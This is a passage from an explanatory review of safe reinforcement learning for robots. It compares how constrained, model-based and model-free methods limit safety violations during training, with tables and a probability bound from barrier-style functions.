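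The *CRAX* benchmark uses another measure, the average amount by which the cost exceeds the budget during training. This measure ignores costs below the budget, so a robot that incurs a cost of exactly 25 in every episode gets a perfect score of zero. On a task where a humanoid had to stay below a speed limit, all four constrained methods in this comparison finished within the budget, but three had exceeded it earlier in training and the fourth barely learned the task. P3O, which raises its penalty as violations continue, learned faster than two Lagrangian methods on five of the eight tasks. It also had the largest average excess on all but one of the tasks where any method went over the budget. On the humanoid task, its average excess was larger than the budget.

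*RECREG* (2026) reports violation rates on Safety Gym tasks, averaged over five random seeds. DreamerV3, which has a learned model but no constraint, earned the most reward but didn't meaningfully reduce its violations. A learned model therefore doesn't make a robot safer if the robot's objective ignores safety. Two methods that can override unsafe actions had low violation rates but earned less reward. A Lagrangian method earned more than those two and less than DreamerV3, but it had more difficulty reducing violations than those two did, probably because its penalty fluctuated.

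However, a learned model can reduce the total by shortening training. In *Safe Continuous Control with Constrained Model-Based Policy Optimization*, Zanger, Daaboul and Zöllner (2021) trained policies partly on simulated data from an ensemble of networks. They added up the cost each method incurred before producing a policy that met the safety limit and reached a given reward.

| Task | With learned model | Three model-free methods |
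|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot near walls | 18,000 | 385,000–527,000 |
| Half-cheetah behind a moving object | 58,000 | 100,000–515,000 |
| Four-legged robot on a circular path | 107,000 | 1,548,000–2,395,000 |

The model-based method kept to the limit slightly less consistently during training than the model-free ones, but it had fewer violations in total because it needed far fewer steps. The experiments used only two to four random seeds per method. The robot was given the exact rule for a violation, so it had to learn its dynamics but not what was dangerous. In preliminary tests on Safety Gym, where the robot couldn't observe its full surroundings, the method performed poorly.

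### The first 10,000 steps with robust CEM

Liu and colleagues' robot had a harder problem because it had to learn both its dynamics and the danger zone. An ensemble of four or five networks predicts the next state, and a classifier predicts whether that state is a violation. The classifier trains on separate stores of safe and unsafe data so that the rare violations aren't lost among the safe examples.

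Their planner, robust CEM, calculates the cost of each action sequence using the ensemble's worst prediction at every step. It then chooses its elites much as CAP does, by reward among the sequences that meet the constraint, or by lowest cost if none do. Two other planners, ordinary CEM and random shooting, used the same learned models but subtracted a large penalty from the reward. Random shooting draws 5,000 sequences once and acts on the best. The study therefore compares a constraint with a penalty while the robot is still learning, which none of the three direct comparisons described earlier did.

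The next table shows the average number of violations in the first 10,000 training steps, over three random seeds.

| Task | Robust CEM | CEM with penalty | Random shooting with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple robot, easier course | 16 | 184 | 169 |
| Simple robot, harder course | 231 | 746 | 601 |
| Car, easier course | 7 | 104 | 139 |
| Car, harder course | 96 | 578 | 509 |

Robust CEM had 3 to 15 times fewer violations than CEM with a penalty, but got slightly less reward. It still violated the constraint in 2.3% of its steps with the simple robot on the more difficult course, so the constraint was not a hard one in practice.

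Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to how CEM chooses its elites. The planner draws 500 sequences per round and keeps 12 as elites. If only three of the 500 are safe, CEM with a penalty fills the other nine places with unsafe sequences, which shift the next round's samples towards the danger. Raising the penalty can't prevent this, because all 12 elites count equally. Robust CEM uses only the three safe sequences as elites.

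This is a weakness of CEM with a penalty, but it affects the choice of elites only when fewer than 12 of the 500 sequences are safe. It also can't explain the results for random shooting, which has no elites and had about as many violations. Liu and colleagues write that both penalised planners gave up safety for reward. A large enough penalty should prevent this whenever the model predicts the violation. Their penalty may therefore have been too small, and a larger one might have closed part of the gap.

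Liu and colleagues began by collecting 5,000 random steps, and they don't say whether the first 10,000 training steps include them. If those steps are excluded, the true failure totals are higher for all three planners.

On the easier course with the simple robot, the model-based planners converged after another 5,000 steps, for a total of 10,000. The model-free method TRPO-Lagrangian needed 4 million. Liu and colleagues call their approach 40 times more sample efficient, but the ratio of these step counts is 400, or 800 excluding the random data. The planner also received the relative positions of objects instead of the benchmark's usual simulated lidar readings, which made the dynamics easier to learn.

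For violations, they say only that the model-free totals were several orders of magnitude larger. A rough estimate supports this. The model-free methods had a target of 10 violations per episode. If TRPO-Lagrangian had met this target throughout its 4 million steps, in 1,000-step episodes, it would have had 40,000 violations, 2,500 times robust CEM's 16. Longer training accounts for a factor of 400 and the higher rate per step for a factor of only about 6, so on this estimate fast learning prevented far more violations than careful planning did.

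### Learning about a hazard without meeting it

Latyshev and colleagues describe the same conflict between model accuracy and safety that Brunke and colleagues do. They add that avoiding hazards perfectly would require complete knowledge of them in advance.

Suppose two fields look identical to a robot's sensors, but one has mud in the middle and the other is firm throughout. As long as the robot stays out of the middle, it collects the same data in both fields, so no algorithm can tell them apart. It must either avoid the middle of both, and lose the shortcut across the firm one, or enter both and get stuck in the mud. To tell them apart safely, the robot needs extra information, such as a camera that detects wet ground or an assumption that the ground softens gradually.

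The robot doesn't need an accurate model everywhere, however, which narrows the conflict. Massiani, Heim and Trimpe (2021), in *On exploration requirements for learning safety constraints*, start with a controller that would do the task well if there were no danger. A constraint only has to change the controller's actions that would lead to failure. It must therefore allow the safe action closest to the controller's choice and exclude all unsafe actions that are at least as close. Massiani and colleagues call these unsafe actions the critical set, and prove that the constraint can be wrong about all other unsafe actions without affecting the result. For example, a robot that only crosses the field to its goal never has to learn about a swamp behind the starting point.

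They tested this on a simulated hovering craft with one state variable and one control. The algorithm started with a cautious estimate of the safe actions and updated it after each step. If the estimate contained any safe actions, the algorithm chose the one closest to the original controller's choice. Otherwise it could try any action. It ran 20 episodes of at most 10 steps, and an episode ended early if the craft failed.

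The craft entered the failure set four times, the last in episode 15. After 196 samples, the learned controller kept it safe in nearly every state where safety was possible. On average, its actions differed from the best safe ones by 2% of the control range, although the estimate still left out 43% of the safe actions. When Massiani and colleagues replaced the original controller with random actions, the critical set included every unsafe action from a recoverable state, so the algorithm had to learn almost the whole boundary.

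Four failures are few for a method with no dynamics model, but they occurred in only 20 episodes of a very simple problem. The algorithm also explores the critical set, the unsafe actions that the original controller would tend to choose, until it has learned to exclude them. Learning less about the world therefore reduces the number of failures but doesn't prevent the most relevant ones.

A designer who knows the danger zone can avoid some failures by learning only the dynamics. Majumdar, Singh and Soudjani (2026), in *Kernel-Based Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, learn a function that is low at the start and high in the specified unsafe states. Unlike the barriers described earlier, a larger value here means more danger. If the function is at most $\eta$ at the start and at least $\nu$ in every unsafe state, and rises by at most $c$ per step on average, then

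$$\Pr(\text{failure within } T \text{ steps}) \le \frac{\eta + cT}{\nu}.$$

With $\eta = 0.01$ and $\nu = 1$, a detour of 165 steps has a failure probability of at most 9% if $c = 0.0005$. If $c = 0.01$, the bound is above 1, which is too loose to be useful. The algorithm uses exploration data to estimate the expected rise, so the guarantees are weakest on the first few crossings and improve as the data accumulate.

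Training in a simulator can avoid real failures altogether. In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026), a model-free method spent roughly 50,000 steps on the grass while learning a driving task. The methods that trained entirely in a learned simulator took no unsafe steps in the real environment during training. But a learned simulator shares the limit Nakamura and colleagues describe for their filter, so it needs some recorded driving on the grass to predict what happens there.
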